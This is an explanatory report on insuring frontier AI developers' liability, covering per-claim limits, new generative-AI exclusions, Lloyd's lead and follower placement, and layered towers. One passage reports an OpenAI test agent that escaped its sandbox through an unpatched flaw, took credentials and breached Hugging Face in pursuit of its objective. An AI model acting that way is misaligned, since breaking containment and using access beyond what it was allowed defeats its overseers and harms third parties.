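# Insuring the liability of frontier AI developers: subscription markets, layered towers and pools

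## What a frontier AI developer could owe, and what insurance it can buy now

Liability insurance pays the damages a policyholder owes to other people, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. Companies of every size buy it, including frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But a model that millions of people and businesses use could, in a bad case, do far more harm than an ordinary policy would pay for.

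Other industries reached that point long ago, and insurers responded by dividing the risk. Several insurers each take a percentage of one policy. Brokers stack policies in layers, so that each starts to pay when the one beneath it runs out. For some risks, insurers or policyholders put money into a common pool. No developer is known to have a programme of this kind on the scale of a billion dollars for catastrophic AI liability. That liability is what a developer may owe third parties after a single event that causes hundreds of millions of dollars of harm or more.

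### How a liability policy works

The policyholder pays a premium for the policy, normally once a year. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. Suppose a company has a limit of $10m above a retention of $1m. If a court awards $8m against it, the company pays $1m and the insurer pays $7m. If the award is $15m, the insurer pays $10m and the company pays the other $5m.

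Many policies have one limit for the whole policy period and a lower limit for each claim. The per-claim limit matters a good deal for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a technology firm with a $5m per-claim limit whose data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. Because all 50 lawsuits come from one error, they count as one claim, and the insurer owes at most $5m in total.

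Large companies buy insurance through a broker, which finds insurers and negotiates the policy wording on the buyer's behalf. Marsh and Aon are two of the biggest brokers. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, from firms such as Munich Re, so part of any large loss ends up with companies the policyholder never dealt with.

Moral hazard and adverse selection are serious problems in this market. Moral hazard is the weakening of a policyholder's incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss, and higher limits leave more room for it. Insurers counter it by making the policyholder bear the first part of a loss (the retention), inspecting its operations and making cover depend on precautions. Adverse selection arises when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. The riskiest buyers are then the most eager for cover, so the insurer raises its price and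 safer buyers drop out. An insurer with thousands of similar policyholders can tolerate some adverse selection because its mistakes average out. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each knows things about its own models that an underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides whether to accept a risk, and at what price) would struggle to find out.

### What a developer could owe

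The law on who pays after an AI accident is unsettled. Aki Hussain, chief executive of the insurer Hiscox, thinks it is too early to tell how American courts will treat liability for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. His view appears in Portfolio's *Elszabadult AI-ügynökök, felelős vezérigazgatók?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting. Much of the argument will be between the developer and the deployer, the business that uses the developer's model in its own products or operations. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the deployer may blame the model, and the developer may reply that the deployer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. The sums below are therefore what a developer could owe if courts rule against it.

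Bodily injury is the gravest kind of claim now in court. Plaintiffs brought wrongful death suits over AI systems in 2025 and 2026, whereas a few years earlier the typical complaint was that an AI system had invented a refund policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) takes this change as a sign that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. An analyst at the research firm Gartner expects the number of deaths worldwide in which AI played some part to pass 2,000 by the end of 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. The estimate includes cases where AI contributed only a little, so it is a poor guide to how many cases a developer would lose in court. Developers may also lack a defence that earlier internet companies had. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post,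 but Moody's Analytics doubts that it will help a company whose own model helped write the words, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026.

A copyright suit has already cost Anthropic $1.5bn. Authors sued the company for training its models on their books without permission, and a court gave final approval to the settlement in July 2026, Portfolio reports. The loss is as large as a catastrophe, but it arose from a dispute over a decision the company took deliberately. An insurer that had agreed in advance to cover it would have been betting that the company's legal advice was right.

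A cyberattack can begin with the developer's own agent. While OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking abilities, the agent escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment, through an unpatched flaw, took login credentials and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* stresses that the agent had not malfunctioned but had taken the most efficient route to its objective. A customer could also use a model to attack others deliberately. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A criminal with access to a similar model could attack a great many victims, who would be unlikely to recover their losses from the criminal and might instead sue the developer for weak safeguards.

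One defect could also harm many deployers at once. According to a figure that Trout and colleagues cite, three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. If a faulty update made agents at thousands of businesses send payments to the wrong place, each business could claim against the developer, and an insurer that had paid a business for its loss could normally sue the developer in that business's name.

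Most claims involve one victim or one customer and a sum that a large developer can pay from income. Near the top of this range is the claim by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that wants more than $110m from Google because its AI search summaries described a nonexistent state lawsuit against the company. Kevin Kalinich, a specialist in digital risks at Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap* (2026). He was more worried that a widely used model would fail and lead to thousands of claims at once.

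Trout draws the line in a similar place. Brokers generally expect existing policies, counting those of developers and of their customers, to respond to most or all of the AI harms seen so far. For catastrophes Trout expects nearly the opposite. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and their per-claim limits are far below their total limits. If a foreign government used a model to bring down a power grid, an insurer could point to two of those exclusions before anyone looked at the limit. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents and so gains if buyers think their present cover inadequate. Standard policy wordings bear out the point about exclusions all the same.)

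The ordinary policies of a developer divide the ground roughly as follows.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A customer's financial loss from wrong information, faulty code or an agent's unauthorised transaction; sometimes copyright | Per-claim limits; little use for deaths or physical damage |
| Commercial general liability | Injury or property damage when the model is part of a physical product | Insurers may now add exclusions for generative AI |
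| Cyber | In unusual cases, a security hole or data breach that the developer's agent caused or made worse | Usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Suits against executives over their decisions and statements | Protects the executives, with no cover for the company's debt to outside victims |

The D&O policy has attracted attention since the Hugging Face breach. Tim Rayner of the insurance data company Verisk argues that responsibility for the breach extends to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Portfolio reports that other insurers and lawyers accept the theory but told the Financial Times that it has no precedent. Shareholders would have to prove that poor management of the risk had harmed the company.

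### The cover on sale

Anthropic has warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appears in the registration statement for its share offering, filed on 26 October 2026 according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes it. The National Law Review cites another passage, in which Anthropic calls the market for AI-specific insurance nascent and says that it may fail to get some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Lawyers write such passages partly to protect a company from later suits by its own shareholders, so they tend to be pessimistic. But an insurer has also described a lack of cover. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer affiliated with the Lloyd's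 of London market, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

The only public figure for a frontier developer's own AI cover is a year old and disputed. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* repeats the figure and compares it with lawsuits that could cost billions. Nobody has published the policy, and the headline limit doesn't show which harms are covered, how much is available for any one claim, or how much other lawsuits have already used up.

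Policies written specifically for AI are smaller still. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50m, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. Armilla, which sells AI liability policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, entered the market in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25m per organisation in January 2026, according to *does my business insurance cover ai errors 2026* on Insure Your Agent, a website for business buyers. AIUC offers up to $50m, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional newsletter. A buyer who managed to get the maximum from all three would have $125m of cover.

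Most AI insurance on sale now is not aimed at frontier developers. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB sells its AI policy to small and medium businesses. AIUC's customers are start-ups that sell AI products to large companies and need to reassure them. Technology E&O comes closest, since insurers write it for firms that supply AI tools rather than use them, as Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains. A policy like Munich Re's, which covers a model's errors, could also suit a developer that has promised customers a certain standard of performance. But both mainly cover financial loss after a product has worked badly, so neither is an obvious fit for injury claims from large numbers of third parties.

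The terms of the new products narrow their coverage further. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026) found that some cover only a model named in the policy and used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its developer cannot fully explain it. Anthropic also concedes in its filing that developers cannot fully control any given output. A black-box exclusion might therefore leave a frontier developer with almost no coverage.

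Trout puts the largest single liability and property policies ever written in the low billions of dollars, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators. Some companies hold several, and Trout puts the ceiling on any one company's total cover at $20bn. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of Aon, QBE and Generali and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, think AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, provided that insurers share data, standards and catastrophe models. They also describe an AI disaster with $100bn in direct damage, five times Trout's ceiling. Insurers seem to offer less cover for AI than for airlines because they lack knowledge and confidence, which may change, but above $20bn they lack the money.

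### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent cover, meaning that it falls under policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. These are standard cyber, E&O and general liability policies that insurers wrote before AI agents were a concern, and insurers have charged no premium for the AI risk. Courts tend to read ambiguous insurance contracts in the policyholder's favour, as Trout notes, but a developer may still have to sue its insurer for payment while its victims are suing it.

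In the 2010s, insurers found that they were paying for cyberattacks under ordinary property and liability policies, so they excluded those losses and then sold cyber insurance separately. They have moved faster with AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of Verisk that drafts the standard forms most American insurers use, published a set of optional exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes generative AI from both main parts of a general liability policy. CG 40 48 excludes it only from the part that covers harms such as defamation, and CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI from cover for products and completed work (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

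Insurers took up the forms quickly. By 31 July 2026 they had made 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of those were in force. These figures come from a count by the insurance seller Trades Coverage, which Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Bloomberg Law instead gives 2,369 as the number filed for general liability. The count is by state, so an insurer that files in forty states can appear forty times. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which cites reporting from April 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants.

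A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, but many insurers have not yet done so. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. Bloomberg Law regards the rollout as limited so far and advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data loss, which an insurer could read broadly enough to exclude an AI claim. Brokers are also opposing AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, the head of Marsh's broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and warned that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere.

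*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research institute RAND in September 2026, examines AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings in the United States. Misinformation dominated the incidents, while the lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. This is rather discouraging for a developer worried about catastrophe, because an underwriter who studied these records would learn mostly about false statements and copyright. The report also describes a mismatch between businesses' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market, and identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses across many kinds of policy at once.

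The filings concern the admitted market, where state regulators review an insurer's wording before it goes on sale. A frontier developer would place most of a very large policy elsewhere, with specialist American insurers or in London, where the parties negotiate the wording. The standard exclusions can still affect the developer in two ways. If an insurer attached CG 40 47 to the developer's own general liability policy, the policy would cover almost nothing, because generative AI is the developer's whole business. And a deployer whose insurer has excluded AI must bear an AI-related loss itself or recover it from someone else, most obviously the developer.

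### Why a developer would buy, and why it might not

One reason for a developer to buy insurance is that, as Trout observes, large companies will hardly do business with a supplier that has no general liability and cyber policies. A policy also shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and staked its own money on it, even when the limit is small compared with the possible loss. Insurers often test the AI system before they quote, which amounts to an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public. In July 2026 Anthropic hired Monica Shokrai, who had run business risk and insurance for Google Cloud, to work with insurers on AI cover, according to Coverager's *Anthropic hires Monica Shokrai to lead business risk and insurance*.

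Survival is also a reason to buy insurance, though a weaker one than it was. In the copyright case, Anthropic's lawyers told the court that the damages could be "potentially business-threatening". By 30 June 2026 the company held $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments, according to the filing figures Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A billion dollars of insurance is less than 1% of that total, so the company could cover a loss of that size itself and avoid paying for an insurer's expenses and profit margin.

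Even a wealthy developer may need insurance, partly because its money is already committed. Anthropic has promised to spend around $450bn on computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. A large judgment would also tend to come when customers were leaving, regulators were scrutinizing the company and lenders were nervous. Still, the richest developers could survive any loss that insurers might realistically cover. Trout considers a $20bn liability and concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. Insurance matters more to the survival of smaller developers.

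A rich company can also insure itself. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits and has discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the single company it insures. OpenAI said at the time that it had no captive. Microsoft, Meta and Google have all used captives. A captive gives a company a disciplined way to save for losses and avoids disputes with an outside insurer over claims, but the money is still the group's own, and a single large claim can empty the fund.

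Knowing its own models better than an insurer does also discourages a developer from buying insurance. If it believes its models are safe, any premium that allows for the insurer's ignorance will look too high. It could show underwriters its records and test results, but those are among its most valuable secrets and might be used as evidence in court. The developer's confidence may also be misplaced. Trout expects founders of young, fast-growing companies to be overconfident and to give too little weight to disasters that have not happened yet. If so, the companies that most need cover may be the slowest to ask for it.

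### An example developer

A hypothetical developer has decided to buy insurance. It has large enterprise customers, new public shareholders and enough cash to pay the first $100m of any loss, so it sets its retention at $100m and asks its broker for $1bn of cover above that. If a court ordered it to pay $700m after a single event, it would pay $100m and its insurers would pay $600m. The developer would also have to pay any part of a loss above $1.1bn.

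The billion requested is more than three times the disputed figure for OpenAI and twenty times Munich Re's limit for a model's errors. That amount would be ordinary for an airline. No single insurer is likely to take all of it, so the broker has to find a group of insurers to share it.

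## Placing the risk with a lead underwriter and followers

The example developer wants $1bn of cover, and its broker begins with the primary layer, which pays the first $100m above the developer's retention. In a subscription market such as Lloyd's of London, the broker first persuades one insurer, the lead underwriter, to set a price and terms. Other insurers, the followers, then take shares of the same policy. Lloyd's is a marketplace of insurers called syndicates. Each syndicate has its own investors and underwriters, and syndicates often share policies with insurance companies outside Lloyd's.

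The practice is at least two centuries old. *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market*, a Lloyd's Market Association study of how the arrangement works today, quotes evidence the broker James Barnes gave to a parliamentary committee in 1810. He said that Lloyd's always had people who understood each kind of risk, and that others would follow once someone they trusted had begun a policy. Barnes was talking mainly about ships, which underwriters had been insuring for generations. Nobody has comparable experience of catastrophic AI liability, so it is much harder to say whom others should follow.

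### The submission, the quote and the slip

The broker first writes a submission, which describes the buyer, its past claims and the cover it wants. A frontier developer's submission would also have to explain what its models can do and how it tests them. Few underwriters could tell a thorough set of safety tests from a superficial one.

The broker shows the submission to several potential lead insurers and asks them for quotations. A quotation binds nobody, according to i-law's *Marine Insurance*, a legal textbook that sets out traditional London practice. Once the developer decides to go ahead, the broker draws up the slip, which summarises the main terms and has space for each insurer to record its share. Lloyd's requires syndicates to use a standard form for most slips, as set out in *Market Reform Contracts/Contract Certainty*. The lead usually amends the draft, agrees the premium and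 writes its line, or share, which is 20% in the example.

Most of the competition over price happens before the lead underwriter commits to a share of the risk. The European Commission worried that leads and followers were aligning their premiums upwards, and it commissioned a study of subscription markets from Ernst & Young. *E&Y Report for EU on pools and line slips* (2013), a summary by the law firm HFW, reports that followers typically accepted the lead's price and terms, but that the study found no agreement among insurers to do so. Insurers competed hard for the lead position, and buyers thought that negotiating with each follower afterwards would cost more than it saved. Buyers can still negotiate with insurers separately. On some large contracts, different insurers charge different prices for the same cover, and London's standard form prohibits an insurer from demanding better terms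 that a later one obtains.

Ernst & Young relied on what market participants told it when buyers had plenty of insurers to choose from, so its finding may not apply to AI, where there are few potential leads. Several brokers told the Lloyd's Market Association that three to five quoting leads are usually enough to keep a specialised class of business competitive, but other interviewees put the minimum at ten to fifteen. The example developer might struggle to find three. If only one insurer quotes, the followers will be copying a price set without competition.

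Once the lead has written its line, the broker takes the slip to potential followers, and each one that joins writes the percentage it will take. As i-law explains, every line is a separate contract with the developer. It normally binds the insurer even if the broker never fills the rest of the slip. In practice, insurers will let a buyer cancel if the slip isn't filled, though they may charge for the days they covered the risk.

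### Signing down and separate liability

Suppose eleven followers each write 10% of the primary layer. With the lead's 20%, the slip adds to 130%. London custom allows the broker to collect more than 100% and then cut every line in proportion, which is called signing down. Each insurer's signed line is its written line multiplied by 100/130.

An insurer can avoid the cut by writing "to stand" after its percentage, or by writing its line as a sum of money. If the lead does this, its line stays at 20%, and the followers' lines, which total 110%, are multiplied by 80/110 to fit the remaining 80%. Electronic placing platforms do this calculation automatically, as Whitespace's *How can I sign lines to stand* describes.

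| | Written line | Signed line, all cut pro rata | Signed line, lead's line stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 20% | 15.4% ($15.4m) | 20% ($20m) |
| Each of eleven followers | 10% | 7.7% ($7.7m) | 7.3% ($7.3m) |
| All followers together | 110% | 84.6% ($84.6m) | 80% ($80m) |
| Total | 130% | 100% ($100m) | 100% ($100m) |

Brokers overfill slips on purpose to show the business to the market, test appetite for it and leave room for the client to increase its cover later. Underwriters expect their lines to be reduced, so they write larger ones than they want to keep, often relying on the broker's estimate of the reduction.

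That habit could go wrong with a new kind of risk. Suppose the lead in the example wants about 15% but writes 20% because the broker has predicted a total of 130%. If nervous followers write only 60%, the total reaches 80% and nobody's line shrinks. The lead then has $20m at stake instead of the $15m it wanted, and the developer is $20m short of cover. A broker placing catastrophic AI liability for the first time would have no earlier placements on which to base a prediction, so a careful lead would probably write only what it was happy to keep and mark the line "to stand".

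After a loss, each insurer owes only its own share. If an event costs the developer $160m, the developer pays the first $100m and the primary layer owes $60m. With lines cut pro rata, the lead pays $9.2m and each follower $4.6m. If one follower is insolvent, the other eleven insurers don't make up the difference, and the developer is $4.6m short unless a guarantee fund pays. So the developer has reason to care about the finances of all twelve insurers, not only the lead's.

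### What keeps a lead honest

Followers' most direct assurance is that the lead has its own money at risk in the policy. In the example, a mistake that costs the primary layer $100m costs the lead $15.4m. All twelve insurers have agreed to the same wording, and each pays a fixed share of any loss to the layer, whatever its size, so the lead cannot keep the safer part of the layer and leave the dangerous part to the followers.

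Signing down weakens this assurance, because followers' trust in the lead can draw in so much capacity that the lead's own share shrinks and it has less to lose. If followers wrote 180% of the layer instead of 110%, the lead's 20% line would be cut to 10%. On an unfamiliar risk, followers might sensibly ask for the lead's line to stand at 20%, even though their own lines would shrink further.

A lead also needs followers for its next policy. *Reinsurance Trading in Lloyd's of London*, by Smets, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, reports on a year of observing underwriters there. The firms competed for ratings, market share and profits, but their underwriters were gentlemanly towards competitors and put long-term relationships ahead of short-term profit. Earlier research cited in the study found that members of such communities enforce their norms by watching one another and ostracising offenders.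 An underwriter who misled followers to complete one placement could lose their support for years.

There are too few frontier developers for a lead to build its reputation on AI policies alone. But the same underwriters also work together on cyber, aviation and energy risks, and a lead that behaved badly on AI would probably suffer for it in those markets. Paula Jarzabkowski, who has studied reinsurance markets since 2009, thinks the system depends on relationships that last through several cycles of high and low prices, according to Insurance Journal's *Reinsurance Market's Evolution Could Affect Its Stability* (2015).

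Followers can also refuse a risk. Jarzabkowski describes reinsurers analysing a risk separately and quoting for the share they want, and calls the result a "wisdom of crowds". When the lead has already fixed the price, a follower can only choose the size of its line or decline. If enough followers decline, the broker has to return to the lead and ask for a higher price or narrower terms.

Olmez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Dynamics of the Specialty Insurance Market*, included followers of this kind in a simulation of Lloyd's. Each follower works out its own price, compares it with the lead's and takes a larger line when the lead's price looks good. (The paper divides the follower's price by the lead's and treats a result above one as good. This seems backwards, because a follower that would have charged more should take a smaller line.) With followers, premiums stayed close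 to the fair price of $300,000 over fifty simulated years and no syndicate became insolvent. Without them, premiums varied more and at least one syndicate failed.

This is fairly weak evidence for sharing a catastrophic risk. The run with leads and followers included only routine, independent losses, while in the runs that included catastrophes, each syndicate insured its risks alone. Olmez and colleagues also found that sharing made the syndicates' results move together. That does little harm when claims are small and frequent, but after a catastrophe all the insurers on a slip would lose money at the same time.

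### What the developer pays for following

In *To Follow the Lead or Retrocede to Followers* (2024), Chang Liu, an economist at the University of Mannheim, examines whether the client gets a good price when followers copy the lead. The model concerns reinsurance, but the placement works the same way. Several leads each form a private estimate of the same risk and compete on price. Followers have no information of their own. They supply capital, accepting the lead's price for whatever share the winning lead cannot hold itself.

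The leads in this model face the winner's curse, because the lowest quotation wins and tends to come from the insurer that has most underestimated the losses. A rational lead adds a margin to its price to allow for this. Followers charge the client the same price, so they collect the margin too, although they have done no analysis.

Liu compares this with a design in which the winning lead first takes the whole risk, the client publishes all the bids, and the lead then sells shares to followers in a second auction. Followers can now infer from a low first bid that the lead considers the risk a good one, which raises the price the lead can get for the shares. Leads therefore bid lower. The client pays less, the lead earns more and the followers' profit falls to zero.

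The alternative would be difficult to use for the example developer. An insurer would have to commit to the full $100m, twice Munich Re's limit for a model's errors, before knowing whether anyone would share it. Followers might also stay away if they had no prospect of profit, and capital is the hardest thing for the developer's broker to get. It may therefore be reasonable to pay followers a margin to take part. But Liu's result shows a weakness in the ordinary arrangement, where a follower can earn that margin while knowing nothing about the risk.

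### When followers do not check

Checking a risk takes time and staff, and a follower with a signed line of 7.7% receives 7.7% of the premium to pay for it. If ten other insurers seem to have examined the developer already, another examination looks wasteful. When every follower reasons like this, all twelve insurers on a slip rely on the lead's assessment alone.

Having several underwriters can add much less protection when the followers rely on the lead's review. Suppose a careful underwriter has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in a developer's safeguards. Three such underwriters working independently would all miss it about 3% of the time, but if two of them simply trust the third, the chance is still 30%. On an AI policy, the chance would be higher than 3% even with diligent followers, because the underwriters would all start from the developer's own submission and might consult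 the same few outside experts.

Brokers add to the pressure to conform by putting small lines at the back of the slip or on a separate sheet, so that followers see the large ones first. A passage quoted by i-law describes the aim as "an impression of confidence". The slip also lists only the insurers that agreed to take part, so followers cannot tell from it how many others the broker approached.

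The Lloyd's Market Association commissioned the consultancy Oxbow Partners to study how leads and followers behave, and the study was published in February 2026. Between October and December 2025, the consultants interviewed 41 people, 23 from insurers and 15 from brokers. They also collected 60 survey responses, 49 of them from insurers. Interviewees universally rejected "blind follow", the practice of accepting a lead's terms and price without making one's own assessment.

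In practice, followers are less strict than this suggests. The same study reports that those who mainly provide capital may do much lighter underwriting when they trust the insurers at the top of the slip. Many survey respondents also thought that followers could leave underwriting and pricing to the lead, although present regulation makes this very difficult. Insurers would be reluctant to tell a consultant that they follow blindly, so the unanimous interview answers probably overstate how much followers check.

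Lead insurers also do less than their title suggests. Insurers said that on average they led 43% of their premium. The study concludes that much of this is "capacity lead" business, in which the insurer is named first on the slip but has hardly influenced the terms. It may be leading a small layer far above the likely losses, or the Lloyd's share of a policy that a broker has arranged mostly in another country. The finding is more believable because the association represents Lloyd's insurers and has no obvious reason to understate their role. A follower who sees a respected name at the top of an AI slip would need to ask what that insurer had examined.

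### Fees, volume and consortia

Leads on individual policies generally earn no fee from followers. Instead, they get influence over the terms, a larger line if they want one and a better chance of keeping the business next year. Some respondents to the association's survey liked the idea of a leader's fee, but almost all the insurers interviewed opposed it outside contractual arrangements such as consortia. Followers struggled to name any work they could stop doing if they paid one. Leads feared that a fee would make them legally liable to followers for poor pricing or compliance checks. A lead on AI liability would have unusually high costs, particularly for technical testing, so insurers would find it harder to avoid arguing over who pays.

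Fees are already normal in a consortium, a standing agreement that lets a lead bind a group of followers to the risks it accepts. Consortia led by underwriters grew from 3% of Lloyd's premium in 2017 to 7% in 2024, by the Lloyd's Market Association's count. The lead can offer clients a larger line, and followers get business that a specialist has chosen. Consortia can also assemble a lot of cover for high-risk activities. Chubb leads one for ships in the Strait of Hormuz that provides up to $200m each for damage to the ship, the owner's liabilities and cargo, according to Insurance Age's *Multi-million marine war risk consortium launched to support Strait of Hormuz shipping*.

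The drawback is that followers can no longer decline individual risks, while the lead gains income that does not depend on claims. Suppose the example's primary layer went to a consortium with the same shares, and followers paid the lead 5% of their premium. The followers' premium is 5.5 times the lead's, so the fee would add 27.5% to the premium the lead earned on its own line. The lead would keep the fee even if the layer paid out in full. It could still lose $15.4m, but the fee gives it a reason to accept a developer it has doubts about.

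Paying the lead a share of profits instead would help less than one might expect, because a layer that insures against rare catastrophes looks profitable in nearly every year, whether or not its price is adequate. For the profit share to reward adequate pricing, the followers would have to hold it back for many years or reclaim it after a loss.

The problem is worse when the lead is an agency that sells policies on other insurers' behalf, as Armilla does, because such agencies usually live on commission and carry little or none of the loss. Insurance Times reports that Advanced Technology Assurance, a London firm, has launched a facility of up to $750m for data centres and other AI infrastructure, backed by more than ten insurers and reinsurers. It covers risks such as property, hardware and cargo for those who build, finance and operate data centres. The facility was not designed to cover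 a model developer's liability to the public, but it suggests that insurers will back a specialist on large AI projects. If the people who know most about AI work for agencies, the best-informed lead may have the least to lose, unless the followers insist that it put up some capital.

### Who could lead on AI

Insurers and brokers both told the Lloyd's Market Association that the same four things matter most in a lead: flexibility in finding a solution, technical expertise, pricing and speed. They also ranked expertise in claims highly. One chief executive said that a team small enough for its underwriters and claims staff to fit in a black cab was not a true lead. By that standard, perhaps no insurer yet has a large enough team to be a true lead for frontier AI.

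Nuclear insurance is probably the closest precedent. The study finds that star underwriters matter less than they used to in most of the market, but that the expertise and reputation of named individuals still matter a lot in nuclear, where there are few past claims to learn from. *Calculating at the Frontier* (Bednarek, Jarzabkowski and Spee, 2015) helps to explain why. It found that underwriters who price risks without standard models belong to small international groups of specialists with shared methods, based on 382 interviews and observation in fifteen countries. A newcomer can learn those methods, and others in the group can recognise bad work.

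AI liability has hardly any such community. Its specialists would also struggle to keep their knowledge current, because a frontier developer replaces its models within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades on much the same design. A convincing lead would need people who could question the developer's researchers about their tests, lawyers who could foresee how thousands of claims might reach court, and enough capital to take a line so large that losing it would hurt. Large insurers have the lawyers and the capital, while the AI agencies have more of the technical staff, so a partnership seems more likely to make a good lead than either alone.

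Followers would then have to judge how good the lead was. Most insurers at Lloyd's do this informally, from gossip and reputation, but a few score leads on past results and try to separate skill from luck. Past results would be almost useless here. Suppose a good lead accepts only layers with a 1% chance of a large loss each year, while an overconfident lead accepts layers with a 5% chance, believing it to be 1%. Over ten years, the good lead has a 90% chance of avoiding a large loss on a given layer, and the overconfident lead has a 60% chance. A follower who initially thought the lead equally likely to be either kind would, after ten years without a large loss on that layer, be only 60% sure that it was the good one.

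More policies would help if their losses were independent. Five policies over ten years without a large loss would raise the follower's confidence to 89%. But ten years is a very long time in AI, and the follower would learn less than that from five policies because developers use similar methods and face similar attackers.

The market also tends to favour confident leads, because an underwriter who underestimates the danger quotes a lower price, which the broker will usually want. Experienced underwriters know that precise estimates can be unreliable. One of them, quoted in slides by Jarzabkowski (2015), thought it crazy to talk about losses expected once in 500 years when the industry had been drilling in the North Sea for only 40 years. Frontier models have been in commercial use for far less time than that.

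Before a disaster, followers could still ask the lead to write down forecasts of smaller events, such as how often outsiders will get past a model's safeguards in the coming year, and compare them with what happens. They could ask which developers the lead has turned away, and why. They could also consult any insurer that quoted to lead the policy and lost, since it has done its own analysis. If that insurer joins the slip at the winner's lower price, that is mildly reassuring. If it refuses, the other followers should ask why, because the broker is unlikely to volunteer the reason.

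## Building the tower of layers

The example developer has filled its primary layer of $100m and wants another $900m of cover. Most of the twelve insurers on that layer would refuse to take ten times as much each, because an insurer normally caps what it can lose on one customer. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) reports that insurers often limit primary liability policies to about $5m to $10m for the more difficult classes of risk. In Insurance Business' *Excess carriers scale back as tower fragmentation intensifies*, the broker William Cote describes insurers cutting what they commit to any one customer while raising their prices. Anyone who wants a tall tower has to approach more insurers and answer more questions.

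The developer needs many insurers because of their caps, but a large enough group could divide the whole billion by percentage. Layers exist because insurers also differ in the losses they are willing to pay. An insurer with a big claims department may be willing to cover losses near the bottom, where it collects more premium for each dollar of cover and expects to pay fairly often. Another, with plenty of capital but few claims staff, may prefer to cover losses above $500m, accept a smaller premium and almost never pay.

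### Who pays for a loss

A layer's attachment point is the loss at which it starts to pay. In the example, the primary layer attaches at $100m, the middle layer at $200m and the top layer at $500m.

| Who pays | $80m loss | $350m loss | $1.5bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under its retention | $80m | $100m | $100m |
| Primary layer ($100m) | – | $100m | $100m |
| Middle layer ($300m) | – | $150m | $300m |
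| Top layer ($600m) | – | – | $600m |
| Developer, above the tower | – | – | $400m |

The developer pays $500m of the largest loss, most of it because the loss goes past the top of the tower.

A retention that applies to every loss separately can also cost more than it seems. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *What Is Large Account Pricing?* gives the example of a company that keeps the first $1m of each loss and has ten layers of $5m above that. In one year it has 50 claims below $1m, which it pays itself, and 11 larger ones that total $71m. It pays $11m of the $71m in retentions. The ten layers can pay at most $50m in the year, so the company must pay at least another $10m.

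Five unrelated losses of $80m would cost the developer $400m, and no insurer would pay anything. If one event caused the same $400m of harm, the insurers would pay $300m. How much the insurers pay therefore depends heavily on how the policy defines one event.

### When the wording changes partway up

Insurers in the upper layers usually sell a "follow-form" policy, a short document that adopts the terms of the primary policy and adds a few of its own. This saves the broker from negotiating the full terms separately for each layer, and in principle a loss covered by the primary policy is also covered by the policies above it.

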